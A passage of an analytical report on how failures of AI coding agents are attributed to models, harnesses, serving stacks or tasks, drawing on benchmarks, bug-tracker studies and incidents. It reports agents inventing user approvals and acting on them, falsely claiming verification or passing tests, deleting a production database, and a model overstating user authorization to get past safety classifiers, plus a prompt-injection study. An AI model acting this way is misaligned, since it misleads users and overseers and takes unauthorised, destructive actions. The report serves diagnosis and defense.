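| Magentic-One, web and file tasks (44) | 31.8% → 31.8% | 36.4% → 37.1% |

Microsoft calls the 23.6% an absolute improvement, but the largest gain in finding the step is 21.8 percentage points. The figure matches the average relative improvement across the three sets (68%, 3% and 0%). The average gain in percentage points is about eight for the step and seven for the cause.

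Each AgentRx score in the table is also the best of several configurations. The best configuration for finding the failing step on Flash and Magentic-One used only a checklist of questions about each kind of failure, with no constraint violations. The violations helped most on τ-bench, and they raised accuracy from 42.0% to 46.9% on the 27 Magentic-One runs with at most 50 steps. On τ-bench, constraints derived from the run were about as useful as those from schemas and policy, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on having written rules.

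The baseline already outperformed the earlier Who&When judge, which found the exact step in 17.2% of τ-bench runs, even with GPT-5 and a prompt adapted to the new definition.

### How accurate the best methods are

RAFFLES and FALAT are designed to stop a judge model from accepting the first plausible answer. In RAFFLES, the judge proposes a faulty step, other models criticise the proposal and its reasons, and the judge tries again. FALAT first works out how the task should have been done, without looking at the intermediate steps, so that the agents' mistaken reasoning can't influence it. It then marks suspicious steps and labels how each depends on the others. If a step only acts on an earlier error, FALAT traces the blame back to that error. It keeps at most three candidates and considers whether correcting each one would have rescued the result.

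On the runs by automatically generated teams in Who&When, RAFFLES found the exact failing step 51.6% of the time and FALAT 46.0%. They used different underlying models, so the difference doesn't show that RAFFLES has the better procedure. Rafi and colleagues made a fairer comparison between FALAT and CHIEF, another attribution method, because both used the same model. CHIEF scored 37.3% on these runs. On the runs by hand-designed teams, FALAT scored 29.1% and CHIEF 17.0%, both using DeepSeek V3.2.

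A good method finds the exact step in about half of the easier Who&When failures and fewer than a third of the harder ones. AgentRx's 83.3% on Flash is the highest of these scores, but the median Flash run has only three steps, so a random guess on such a run would be right about a third of the time. All these tests accept one answer per run and start with a run already known to have failed, but in practice a silent error might never reach the judge.

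An approximate answer can still save time. On τ-bench, where the median run has 36 steps, AgentRx came within five steps of the failing step in 83.9% of runs, so a developer could start by reading the 11 steps centered on its answer. Judges did better when they had full execution traces and an environment in which they could reproduce the run, according to TraceElephant, a benchmark cited in ReplayRCA.

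### A fixed order of blame

When several things have gone wrong in one run, a method needs a rule for choosing among them. Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026), in *Context2Agent Bench*, use a fixed order. In their benchmark, a coding agent called the builder reads a company's documents and chats and writes a customer support agent. The support agent then handles tickets from simulated customers, and a program checks the result, for example whether the ticket went to the right team or a refund was due. If a check fails, code assigns the failure to the first party that meets its condition:

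| Order | Party | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness | The testing infrastructure or the model provider failed | The ticket runs again and nobody gets the blame |
| 2 | Builder | The support agent breaks the build specification or lacks a rule that the check depends on | The builder gets the blame |
| 3 | Agent | All the rules are there, but the agent missed a detail from the customer, crashed or reached the wrong outcome | The support agent gets the blame |

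A judge model decides whether the support agent's files contain a rule, and it must quote the rule if they do. If the quotation doesn't match the files exactly, ignoring spacing and capitalization, the code counts the rule as absent. This prevents the judge from crediting the builder with a rule that doesn't exist.

Suppose an airline pays for a hotel when a flight is at least 180 minutes late and the passenger is away from home. The builder leaves this rule out, the support agent never asks where the passenger lives, and the passenger gets no hotel. The benchmark checks the builder's condition before the agent's, so it attributes the failure to the builder's missing rule. If those two checks were swapped, it would attribute the same failure to the agent for not asking. Fixing only one of these faults might not get the passenger a hotel. If the provider's service had also broken down during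 the ticket, the benchmark would attribute the failure to nobody, but if it checked the harness last, it would still attribute the failure to the builder.

Across 15,571 conversations, most failed checks were attributed to the support agent. This would still be true if the agent came before the builder in the attribution order. Failures in which both were at fault are currently attributed to the builder, so reversing the two could only increase the agent's share.

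But under the order, the builder is also no longer blamed once the rules are in the files, which has a larger effect. When customers politely asked for payouts they weren't entitled to, roughly nine in ten support agents paid, even when they had the rule against it. These count as the agent's failures under the order, but Devanathan and colleagues themselves point to the builders, who had given the agents refund tools that didn't check eligibility. Most of the few agents that refused had step-by-step checks built in. Even when the simulated airline's support agent had every rule it needed, the share of tickets it resolved fell from about 70% to about a third once its files also contained six or more outdated versions of rules. If the builder's duties included guarding the refund tool and removing old rules, many of the agent's failures would count as the builder's.

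### Faults that the log attributes to the agent

All these methods select from what the log shows, so they may attribute a fault to an agent when it lies in a layer missing from the log. In the invoice case, the harness logged the instruction before the gateway deleted it, then logged the agent's proposal to edit a test. RAFFLES or FALAT would very likely select that proposal as the decisive step. Counterfactual replay would confirm the choice, because the run would succeed with a better proposal. The step would be correct, but if a developer then replaced the model, the gateway could still delete the next instruction.

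Who&When Pro can't test for this mistake, because its labels attribute every failure to an agent. Its dataset card, *whowhen pro*, lists 17 kinds of error, including context loss, badly formed output and wrong tool parameters. In a real product, the harness may have removed the context, and a faulty chat template or parser may have corrupted the output or the parameters. AgentRx has categories for an unreachable tool and for a safety or access block, which together account for about 23% of the Magentic-One failures. Both kinds of failure normally leave a message in the log, so neither category covers a layer that changes the text without leaving one.

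Some newer work includes other layers. *TRACE* (2026) plants faults in the sources from which a harness builds the model's context. In one case, a file of supplier payment instructions sends invoices under $50,000 through the ordinary payment process, but that limit is out of date and the current one is $25,000. A user asks the agent to pay a $45,000 invoice, and the agent skips the purchasing department's review. It ignores one field stating that the invoice needs this review and another showing that approval is pending. Someone who read only the steps would probably blame the agent for ignoring two warnings. The agent arguably should have noticed the conflict, but correcting the file would prevent the same mistake on later invoices.

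VERSE does something similar for the harness, using 1,354 runs that failed after its researchers planted a fault there. The diagnosing model's first choice was the right class of fault in 62.0% of the runs, and the model named the exact step in 36.9%. Knowing the class of fault may be more useful than knowing the step, since the developer has to repair the harness rather than the run.

*Verifying the Verifiers* adds the task as a possible cause of failure. Its system, AutoTriage, lets a judge run code and tests in a sandbox to decide whether the agent failed or the benchmark task was defective. With the best model, agreement with human labels was 0.833 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.929 between people. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task, so giving a judge more layers to choose from can introduce new errors.

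Natural failures sometimes involve these other layers. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 50 failed web tasks. Nine involved the parser or the interface between the agent and the browser, and four had too little recorded to classify. The auditors found no hidden fault in the underlying test system, but the labels for the remaining 37 were too coarse to firmly establish their causes. A method that could attribute failures only to agents would have identified the wrong layer in up to nine of the 50 tasks.

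Replay can separate the layers if the investigator changes what went into the suspected step as well as what came out. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* asks for a version of this as a reporting standard: the same agent should continue from the same restored state, with a history that differs only in the respect that the explanation names. The same approach extends to other layers:

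| What the replay changes at the suspected step | What it means if the run now usually succeeds |
|---|---|
| The output, replaced with a correct one | The failure passed through this step, but the layer is still unknown |
| The input, with lost or outdated text put right | The fault was in building or delivering the context |
| The serving stack, with the same messages and weights | The fault was in the serving stack |
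| The model, with the same messages | The old model was at fault, or the new one makes up for a fault elsewhere |

In the invoice case, either replacing the proposal or restoring the instruction would make the run succeed, but only restoring the instruction would lead the investigator to the gateway. The investigator would need the gateway's record of the text it passed on. Testing the serving stack requires a second host for the same weights, which customers of a closed model may not have.

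None of these benchmarks appears to plant a fault in the serving stack. The missing marker that stopped Kimi K2 from calling tools on vLLM would make a good test case. The log would show the agent writing ordinary text when it should have called a tool, and a judge using Who&When Pro's list could easily label that premature termination by the agent.

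## Bug reports that neither the model nor the harness explains alone

Benchmarks for failure attribution use runs that researchers selected or deliberately damaged, whereas bug reports show what goes wrong for ordinary users and record arguments about who should fix it. Chen and colleagues collected all 32,373 reports filed on the public trackers of four agent projects by April 2026. Two of the projects, Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, are ready-made coding agents. The other two, LangChain and CrewAI, are frameworks that developers use to build their own agents with a model of their choice.

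The researchers searched for what they call agent-reactive bugs and found 255. These bugs appear only when the harness code mishandles a particular response from the model, so inspecting the model or the harness alone would not explain them.

### From 32,373 reports to 255

| Reports remaining | Codex | Gemini-CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 8,523 | 12,662 | 9,314 | 1,874 | 32,373 |
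| Bugs | 6,290 | 4,434 | 6,365 | 1,072 | 18,161 |
| Bugs whose steps include a model call | 2,428 | 2,802 | 5,308 | 750 | 11,288 |
| Bugs with enough discussion | 963 | 1,201 | 545 | 328 | 3,037 |
| Agent-reactive bugs | 82 | 90 | 47 | 36 | 255 |

Automatic filters removed questions, feature requests and bugs that occur before any model call, such as failed installations. The next filter kept reports that had attracted attention. For Codex and Gemini-CLI, a report needed either a linked pull request (a proposed change to the code) or comments from at least three people besides its author. LangChain reports needed both, and CrewAI reports needed a pull request and one other commenter. Two researchers then spent about 150 hours each reading the remaining 3,037 reports, or roughly six minutes of combined time per report.

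The 255 bugs are 8.4% of the reports that people discussed, not of all bugs. The filters probably removed many silent errors, because someone whose agent quietly forgot a task may ask a question instead of filing a bug, may not know how to reproduce the problem, or may get no replies. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. The two researchers independently labelled the same 5% of the reports, but they divided the rest between them and published no rate of agreement.

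Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, read 3,864 closed bug reports from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini-CLI, whether or not anyone had discussed them at length. They attributed 10.0% of the bugs to the model's logic or behaviour, 21.4% to integration with other services and 15.9% to configuration. Because they gave each bug a single root cause, they counted the 38 compaction errors they found as faults in managing context, even if the model had written the bad summary.

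More than half of the bugs they studied came from Claude Code's public tracker. Chen and colleagues excluded Claude Code, citing it as an example of an agent that is closed-source or has no public tracker. Its bug reports could have added to Chen and colleagues' evidence on symptoms, even if outsiders can't easily see how the bugs were fixed.

### What users saw and what triggered it

Silent errors were the most common symptom, appearing in 108 of the 255 reports. In another 71, the session crashed or could not continue. The agent showed a raw error message in 34, repeated a failing action in 33 and stopped responding in 9. The count of silent errors includes only those that somebody noticed.

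The researchers also classified what the model did just before each failure:

| Trigger | Reports | Silent errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignored an instruction | 67 | 54 |
| It gave a tool an argument that the harness couldn't handle | 62 | 9 |
| Its output didn't match the format that the parser required | 49 | 19 |
| It took a valid action that the harness couldn't manage | 23 | 1 |
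| It made a false statement about its work or the user's machine | 20 | 18 |
| It returned nothing | 12 | 3 |
| The context grew too long | 11 | 4 |
| It used the name of a tool or argument that didn't exist | 11 | 0 |

Ignored instructions and false statements account for two thirds of the silent errors. A harness can easily check whether a tool exists or the output has the right format, but a reply that ignores an instruction usually passes those checks because it is still well-formed text.

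The model can trigger a failure without making a mistake. In Codex issue 4337, the model ran an ordinary shell command that took too long. The harness stopped the main process but left a child process running, which kept the output channel open. The harness then waited indefinitely for the output to end.

The trigger may also come from a layer outside the study's two categories. In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that Codex had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes answers that switched to another language mid-sentence. The team traced them to a bug in constrained sampling, the part of the serving stack that limits which tokens the model can produce. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Anyone reading such an answer in a bug report would reasonably have blamed the model. Similarly, a blank response can mean that the model used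 its whole output allowance on reasoning, and an ignored instruction may never have reached the model.

### One kind of argument, several kinds of failure

The 62 reports about unexpected tool arguments show how much the harness affects the symptom:

| Project | Crash | Retry loop | Error message | Silent error | Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini-CLI | 7 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
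| CrewAI | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each harness handles failed tool calls. LangChain often lets the Python exception propagate, which crashes the agent.

When a tool call fails, Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model so that it can try again. Issue 5629 shows how this can become a loop. The model tried to replace a passage that did not exactly match any text in the file. The tool reported no match, and the model reread the file and made the same kind of mistake. This continued until the agent reached its iteration limit or the user closed the session.

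CrewAI often shows the error as the tool's output. In issue 668, the model called a tool for asking another agent a question but left out the argument that names the agent. The harness set the missing argument to None, Python's empty value, and the user received the message `'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'`.

These counts can't show which design is best. Returning the error to the model sometimes wastes tokens in a loop, but it lets the model correct itself, and bug reports leave out the successful corrections. The projects also differ in their models, tools and users, so the harness may not explain the whole pattern. Sending the same recorded tool call to all the harnesses would isolate the harness's effect.

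Some of the arguments were valid. In Gemini-CLI issue 3037, the model wrote a message to accompany a code change and put part of it in backticks, a common way to mark code. The harness passed the message through the command shell, which treats text in backticks as a command, so those words disappeared. A better model would have prevented this only if it had learned to avoid backticks.

### Codex issue 5957: the missing edits

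In issue 5957, a compaction summary left out Codex's edits to a Java project, and the agent started planning again. The new plan was a reasonable response to a summary that mentioned no edits.

Both layers contributed to the failure. The model wrote an incomplete summary, and the harness discarded the history without checking what the summary had left out. Compaction ran as designed, whereas the clearing bug in Claude Code was a programming error. A better summary would have prevented the failure, and so would a harness that added its own list of changed files to every summary. The second fix looks more dependable because the harness can compile that list without relying on the model's judgement.

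The Codex team found in tests that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, though Tibo gives no figures. The team changed the harness to avoid summarizing earlier summaries and added a warning that advises users to keep conversations short. The warning might lead a user to start a new session sooner, but it would not show which edits a summary had lost.

### Codex issue 6562: checks that never happened

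In issue 6562, Codex told a user that it had verified its work. It said it had started a web application with the command `pnpm dev`, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected the data the application sent. The user had never given Codex access to the necessary tools, and the harness had no record of the tool calls.

The model gave the false account, but the harness's log contradicted it, and no code compared the two before the user saw the message. Chen and colleagues suggest that future tests should check an agent's claims against the record of its run.

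*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) shows that software can cheaply compare an agent's final message with its command log. Parikh gave 14 combinations of model and harness six small programming jobs, three times each. The software looked for agents that claimed the tests had passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most combinations never did. The check relies on counts and fixed lists of phrases, so it could miss a false claim in unusual wording.

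Parikh also tested what agents do when a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode. The harness may have caused this difference, but the sample is small. If the harness had no effect, all three better replies would still have come from Gemini CLI about 9% of the time.

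### Who should make the repair

Chen and colleagues recorded where users and developers wanted to repair each of the 255 bugs:

| Where to repair it | Users | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 163 (64%) | 62 (24%) |
| Model | 7 (3%) | 39 (15%) |
| Both | 5 (2%) | – |
| No clear position | 80 (31%) | 116 (46%) |
| No reply from a developer | – | 38 (15%) |

Users pointed to the harness in 66% of the reports, counting the five users who named both layers. For developers, the harness row includes only fixes they merged.

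The researchers describe a clear mismatch between users and developers, but the two directly disagreed in only 19 reports (7%), where the user blamed the harness and the developer blamed the model. That percentage is low partly because developers gave no clear answer in 60% of the reports. The published counts imply that in 62 to 81 reports, the user blamed the harness and the developer either merged a harness fix or blamed the model. Developers disagreed with the user in 23% to 31% of those.

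Ignored instructions caused the most disagreement, with 10 direct conflicts in 67 reports (15%), compared with 9 in the other 188 (5%). Developers blamed the model for 22 of the 67 and merged a harness fix for 11. Even if users had wanted all 11 fixes, the two sides would have disagreed in 10 of 21 cases, so "clear mismatch" fairly describes the argument over ignored instructions. Across all the bugs, developers more often never settled on a repair. Users wrote pull requests for 114 bugs. Developers merged 43 and blamed the model in 4 cases, leaving 67 without a clear outcome.

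The 66% figure also overstates how many users blamed the harness. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source harness, but only OpenAI can retrain its GPT models. A user may therefore have submitted a pull request because the harness was the only part they could change. The study's filters added to this effect by requiring a linked pull request for every LangChain and CrewAI report. The developers' figures have a similar weakness, because a merged fix counts as a harness repair even if the developer believed the model had caused the problem.

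In Codex issue 5807, the agent overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that Codex check whether a file has changed before patching it. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". That answer deserves some weight because OpenAI had experience with the proposed fix.

When a patch failed, an OpenAI model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, so an interruption between the two steps could lose the file. According to Tibo, OpenAI planned to repair both layers by training later models not to do this and, in the meantime, making the harness limit risky sequences of edits.

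In Codex issue 10828, the agent said it was still working, but its turn had ended. The user asked for a notice whenever a run stopped unexpectedly, and a developer replied that there was little to do except improve the model through training. The user has the better argument. The harness may not be able to distinguish an unexpected stop from a normal one, but it can detect that the turn has ended, and a plain notice that the agent had stopped would have corrected the false impression.

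Developers did merge many simpler safeguards. Gemini-CLI now rejects a request to read a file if the path is missing. LangChain now accepts "Not relevant (NO)" where it previously accepted only a bare yes or no. These repairs let the harness handle imperfect responses, so they work even if the model never improves.

### Reproducing a bug with a scripted model

Developers have trouble confirming a bug if the model doesn't repeat the response that triggered it. A test can avoid this by replacing the model with a script that always gives that response. *AGENTBUG-SMITH* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this work for harness bugs that developers have already fixed. The system installs the old version of the code in an isolated environment and writes a test that must fail there in the way the user reported and pass on the repaired version. The test may simulate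 the model and the network, but it must run the real harness code.

One bug in the collection could easily have been mistaken for a model's failure to follow instructions. The agent framework Strands stored the developer's system prompt but left it out when requesting an answer in a structured format, so the model never received the instructions. Testing with a scripted model exposes this fault immediately, because the test can inspect what the harness sends. The fix added one argument to one function call.

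The system reproduced between 20% and 28% of 225 bugs, depending on which AI model it used. Tools designed for ordinary software reproduced at most 14%. Together, the runs with three models reproduced 75 bugs, and a manual check confirmed 74 of them. Most unsuccessful attempts stopped during software setup, for example because of a missing dependency or a full disk, so the low success rate is weak evidence that the model's part in these bugs is hard to recreate. Cheng and colleagues also chose inexpensive models, and stronger ones would probably do better.

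A scripted test shows that a certain response makes the harness fail, but not how often the real model gives that response. The method also needs a merged fix to compare with the old code, so it can't help with reports that developers closed by blaming the model.

### The code that handles model output

Developers could find more of these bugs before users do. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the tests of ten open-source agents, focusing on harness code whose behaviour depends on the model's output. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in this code. When the researchers planted small artificial faults in it, the tests caught 34% of them.

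Coverage varied widely between projects. Kimi Code's tests ran 93% of these lines, and RD-Agent's ran 5%. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable tools that produce realistic model responses and sequences of tool calls, so they could easily test new situations. In a sample of 700 decision points from the ten projects, the tests tried every outcome for 38% of those handling tool actions but only 18% of those handling error recovery. Recovery code helps determine whether a bad argument leads to a crash, a loop or a successful second attempt.

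The researchers also assembled H-Bench, a set of 250 past bugs that the projects' own tests had missed. Their test generator, HarnessTester, detected 43 of them, while the best general-purpose generators detected 2. HarnessTester was given the function or class that contained each bug, so it would probably find a smaller share if it had to search the whole program. It also raised seven false alarms, some because a test gave the harness input that the rest of the program would never produce.

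HarnessTester found 88 previously unknown bugs in recent versions of the agents, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the study appeared. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. It is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets before saving a record of its actions, but it missed any secret in a list inside another list. A model could trigger the leak with a valid tool call and still complete the task correctly, so the user would have no reason to file a bug report.

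## How misattribution delays the discovery of safety failures

A failure that matters for safety may first look like an ordinary bug. The user who finds it has to decide where to report it, and a wrong guess about the cause can send the report to people who can't investigate it. In 2026, users of Claude found a failure with several plausible causes, in which Claude would write an instruction or an approval itself and then act as if the user had sent it.

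### Approvals that no user gave

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) reports first seeing the bug on 27 January. He had asked Claude Code to preview an article and point out the five worst typos or errors. Claude found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft with the errors in it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In another case, Claude asked whether it should search again for some missing flight routes, replied "That's enough, thanks!" in the user's voice, and left the task unfinished.

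Dwyer returned to the subject in April with *Claude mixes up who said what*. By then, a Reddit user had reported that Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (an expensive AI chip) and attributed the order to the user. Dwyer blamed the harness, which he thought was labelling Claude's internal reasoning as messages from the user. Commenters blamed the users, telling Dwyer that the episode should teach him discipline in running his servers and telling the Reddit user not to give an agent so much access to a live system.

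After the April article reached the top of the forum Hacker News, readers described the same behaviour with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. Dwyer added an update that cast doubt on his diagnosis. He also noted that the problem seemed to arise as a conversation approached the context window limit.

The advice about access was sound, since Dwyer had been running Claude Code with its permission prompts switched off. Narrower access would have limited the damage, but it wouldn't have shown where the false messages came from.

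The harness theory also doesn't fully explain where "Please deploy" came from. A labelling error can only assign existing text to the wrong role, and this text reads more like a person's reply than a step in a model's reasoning. A model probably wrote it, though perhaps not the one Dwyer was talking to. An agent that delegates work writes instructions to its subagents in much the same voice, and Dwyer had the impression that Claude was using subagents more. A harness that delivered such an instruction to the wrong conversation would produce the same symptom.

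### What to look for in the log

To settle the question, an investigator has to find where the false message first appears. A proxy's recording of the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers could show three patterns:

| What the log contains | Source of the failure | Repair | Meaning for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false message first appears in a response from the model | The model wrote the user's part | Train the model not to do so; stop its output when it starts | The model can invent its own authority, possibly in any harness |
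| The message first appears under the user role in a request, and the user typed nothing like it | The harness, or another program that feeds text into it | Correct the code that assigns the role | The model obeyed an apparent order; outsiders may be able to send orders by the same route |
| Every message has the right role, but the model treats another party's text as the user's | The model misreads who is speaking | Train the model; check approvals outside it | Text hidden in a web page could steer the agent in the same way |

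A session can contain more than one of these mistakes. In Dwyer's first case, Claude may have made two, first writing the user's reply and later believing that the user wrote it.

Research on attacks makes the misreading plausible. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge the source of a text by how it sounds rather than by its role label. They planted fake reasoning, written in the style of a model's own thoughts, in user prompts and tool outputs. The models took it for their own, and the attack succeeded 60% of the time against leading models that almost never failed without it. The degree of confusion, measured inside the model, predicted whether the attack would succeed before the model produced any tokens.

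Those experiments used text from an attacker, whereas Dwyer's false message probably came from a model. An investigator could test the same explanation by replaying the step after the false message many times, half with the original wording and half with the same content in Claude's usual style, keeping the assistant label on both. If Claude deployed far more often after the original wording, its judgement of who was speaking would depend on style.

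In Claude Code, as in Codex, the user role doesn't reliably show what a person typed. sg4tech (2026) examined one Claude Code history and found that 86.7% of the entries with that role were not plausibly human input. Anthropic's API treats the results of tool calls as user messages, and Claude Code inserts templates and reminders under the same role. An investigator who searched a long history for text that the user hadn't typed would therefore find thousands of harmless entries. The investigator has to start from the false message and compare it with a record of keyboard input.

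Newer versions of Claude Code send some mid-conversation messages under a separate "system" role, which could help distinguish the harness's text from the user's. vLLM accepted only the user and assistant roles, so it rejected these requests until they could be converted, and Syraxius, in *[Bugfix][Anthropic] Normalize Claude Code system messages*, proposed a fix. But in November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that text attached to a prompt by a "mod", an add-on that Claude itself can write, stays in the user's turn.

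With a proxy, a customer can tell whether the false message came out of the API or went into it, but can't see faults inside Anthropic's serving stack, such as a misplaced control token. The customer might therefore need Anthropic's help to explain why the model wrote the message or treated it as true.

### Harness faults with the same symptom

Claude Code used to treat messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other online services) as if the user had typed them. According to Anthropic's release notes, such a message could approve a pending action in auto mode, where a classifier decides on many actions for the user. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a review of the 58 releases from 21 May to 19 July, includes the fix. It also describes a related change to messages that one session passes to another, which no longer carry the user's permissions.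 The receiving session rejects any approval they contain.

Claude Code also had a timer that could present the model's guesses as the user's answers. If the user stepped away partway through answering a question, the timer eventually submitted the unfinished answer along with the model's guesses for the rest, according to nocode.tech. The timer did not apply to permission prompts, but many teams had switched those off, so the question was their only chance to stop the agent. The release notes for version 2.1.198 didn't mention the timer. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed the timer's default behaviour on 3 July.

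This evidence shows that the same complaint, "Claude acted on an answer I never gave", can have several causes in one product, but not that a harness fault caused Dwyer's cases.

RYSH233's *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026) describes a case in Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. A user of Claude Opus 4.7 reported that on 27 May the agent offered several options and then acted on the reply "I choose B", which the user had never sent. The conversation also contained repeated messages telling the agent to continue after an interruption. The user supplied a request ID and screenshots.

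Cursor's staff identified two faults. The first was in the client, which added the message about an interruption even when the agent had finished its reply, so the agent kept going. The second required both the model's behaviour and a gap in Cursor's software. The model copied the tags that Cursor wraps around a user's request, and the software didn't neutralise them, so the model's text could look like a message from the user. Together, the faults produced a loop that consumed part of the customer's usage allowance.

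### Anthropic's response

The closest Anthropic has come to officially acknowledging these messages is a line in the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.205. The company wrote that notifications about background tasks would now state that no human input had occurred, "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". Anthropic published a longer investigation of the six-week decline of Claude Code, but it does not appear to have published one about these messages.

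The line doesn't specify which layer produced the approvals, but the remedy was a sentence in the prompt, which can only help by changing what the model writes or believes. Anthropic therefore presumably had evidence that the model was part of the problem. The change also fits an example that Dwyer added to his April article. Claude had asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" Some background commands finished before the user answered, and Claude then approved the commit in the user's name.

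The same release stopped the agent from tampering with its saved transcripts in auto mode. Anthropic gave no reason for this rule, but it matters to investigators because a transcript the agent can edit is weak evidence of who approved what. A log kept by a separate proxy is more reliable.

Version 2.1.205, which added the safeguard, came out after version 2.1.201 on 3 July and no later than 19 July, when the review of releases ends. That was between 157 and 173 days after Dwyer's first sighting. The new notice covers background tasks, and neither of Dwyer's January examples clearly involved one, so it might not have prevented them.

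### Could invented consent excuse a broken rule?

Some users have suggested a more worrying explanation, that a model invents user messages because they resolve a conflict between its training to obey its user and its training to complete its task. These aims conflict when a user's rule blocks the easiest way to finish. Suppose the user has said that every test must pass, and one test keeps failing. If the model writes "You can skip that one" in the user's voice and then treats it as a real instruction, it can break the rule while appearing to follow instructions, both in its own reasoning and to anyone who skims the transcript.

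This is a hypothesis, but the known examples are consistent with it, since Claude's invented messages allowed it to deploy, commit code and abandon a failing search. However, Dwyer suspected that users notice the problem only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. Nobody would complain about an invented "please run the tests again", so a collection of complaints can't show whether invented messages favour rule-breaking.

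According to Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, its internal monitoring caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, "sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized". Exaggerating a real permission differs from inventing a message, though either would give the model an excuse. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs, but somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

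Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by running the same tasks with and without a rule that blocks the easy solution, and counting the invented approvals in each group. Suppose they found 12 in 1,000 runs with the rule and 3 in 1,000 without it. If the rule made no difference, a split at least that uneven in that direction would occur about 2% of the time. Because the behaviour is rare, a test with only 50 runs in each group would probably find no invented approvals in either.

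### Results from commands that never ran

Users of Claude Code also reported invented tool results. yurukusa's *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects several bug reports from the program's public tracker, as they stood on 3 June. The title of issue 63538 describes a model that invents tool output "and even a user instruction" when Claude Code cancels part of a batch of commands.

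Claude Code can run several commands at once. If one fails, Claude Code may cancel the others, and their results come back empty or marked as cancelled. Suppose an agent starts a test suite and a connection to a remote server at the same time. The connection fails, Claude Code cancels the tests, and the model reports that all the tests passed. The user sees the kind of message a successful run would produce and may release untested code.

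The users yurukusa cites say the problem disappears or becomes much rarer when they switch from Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.7. That makes the newer model a cause under the counterfactual test. The harness is also a cause, because without the cancellation there would be no missing result for the model to invent. Users of Opus 4.5 had already complained about the cancellations, so the harness's behaviour seems to be older than the invented results. An interaction between that old behaviour and a new model would explain both observations.

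The reports may cover more than one fault. In issue 63884, the model describes results before the commands have finished, which can happen without a cancellation. Issue 62123 is about tool calls that Claude Code couldn't parse, and it had more than 60 reactions from other users, compared with 15 for issue 63538. A developer who treated the three as one problem and started with the most popular report would fix the parser first, even though users can at least see a parsing error.

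yurukusa maintains free tools for catching such claims and sells a handbook on them, which gives the author a reason to present them as one large problem. The advice is still easy to apply: run any doubtful command again by itself and read its output instead of the model's description.

### Four candidates for blame at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Founder Jer Crane, who wrote about the incident the next day, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live data and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and one API call, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes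 rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that it caused a 30-hour outage.

| Party | Contribution | What could have prevented or limited the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | Checking the volume, or asking Crane |
| Cursor | Relied on written rules against destructive commands | Blocking such calls until the user confirms |
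| Railway | Required no confirmation, issued tokens with broad permissions and kept backups on the same volume | A confirmation step, narrower tokens or separate backups |
| PocketOS | Let an agent work with access to live systems; its only other backup was three months old | Restricted access or a recent backup elsewhere |

Crane blamed Railway more than the agent, as Jacobs also notes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Many people who replied to Crane blamed PocketOS. Railway recovered the data after two days.

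These people were mostly arguing about repair and responsibility. Everyone could see which call had deleted the volume, so the dispute didn't delay the discovery of the immediate cause. Crane's emphasis on Railway is reasonable for repair, because a confirmation step and separate backups would protect customers from any agent or careless employee. But it doesn't explain why Claude deleted something nobody had asked it to delete. A better cloud service would make the next such deletion less damaging, but also easier to overlook.

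### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published its answer, which press reports called a confession. "I violated every principle I was given: I guessed instead of verifying," the agent wrote. It listed the checks it had skipped and said it had deleted the volume to fix the credential problem.

A person who confesses may remember a motive that nobody else could know, but a model explaining an earlier action writes new text from whatever is now in its context, including the question. Crane's agent had the rules, the call and an unhappy customer's messages in its context, and could have written the same confession whatever had caused the call. Researchers could test how much such an account adds by giving the transcript to a different model and asking it, "Why did you do this?" If the second model wrote much the same confession, the first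 model's account would add little to the transcript.

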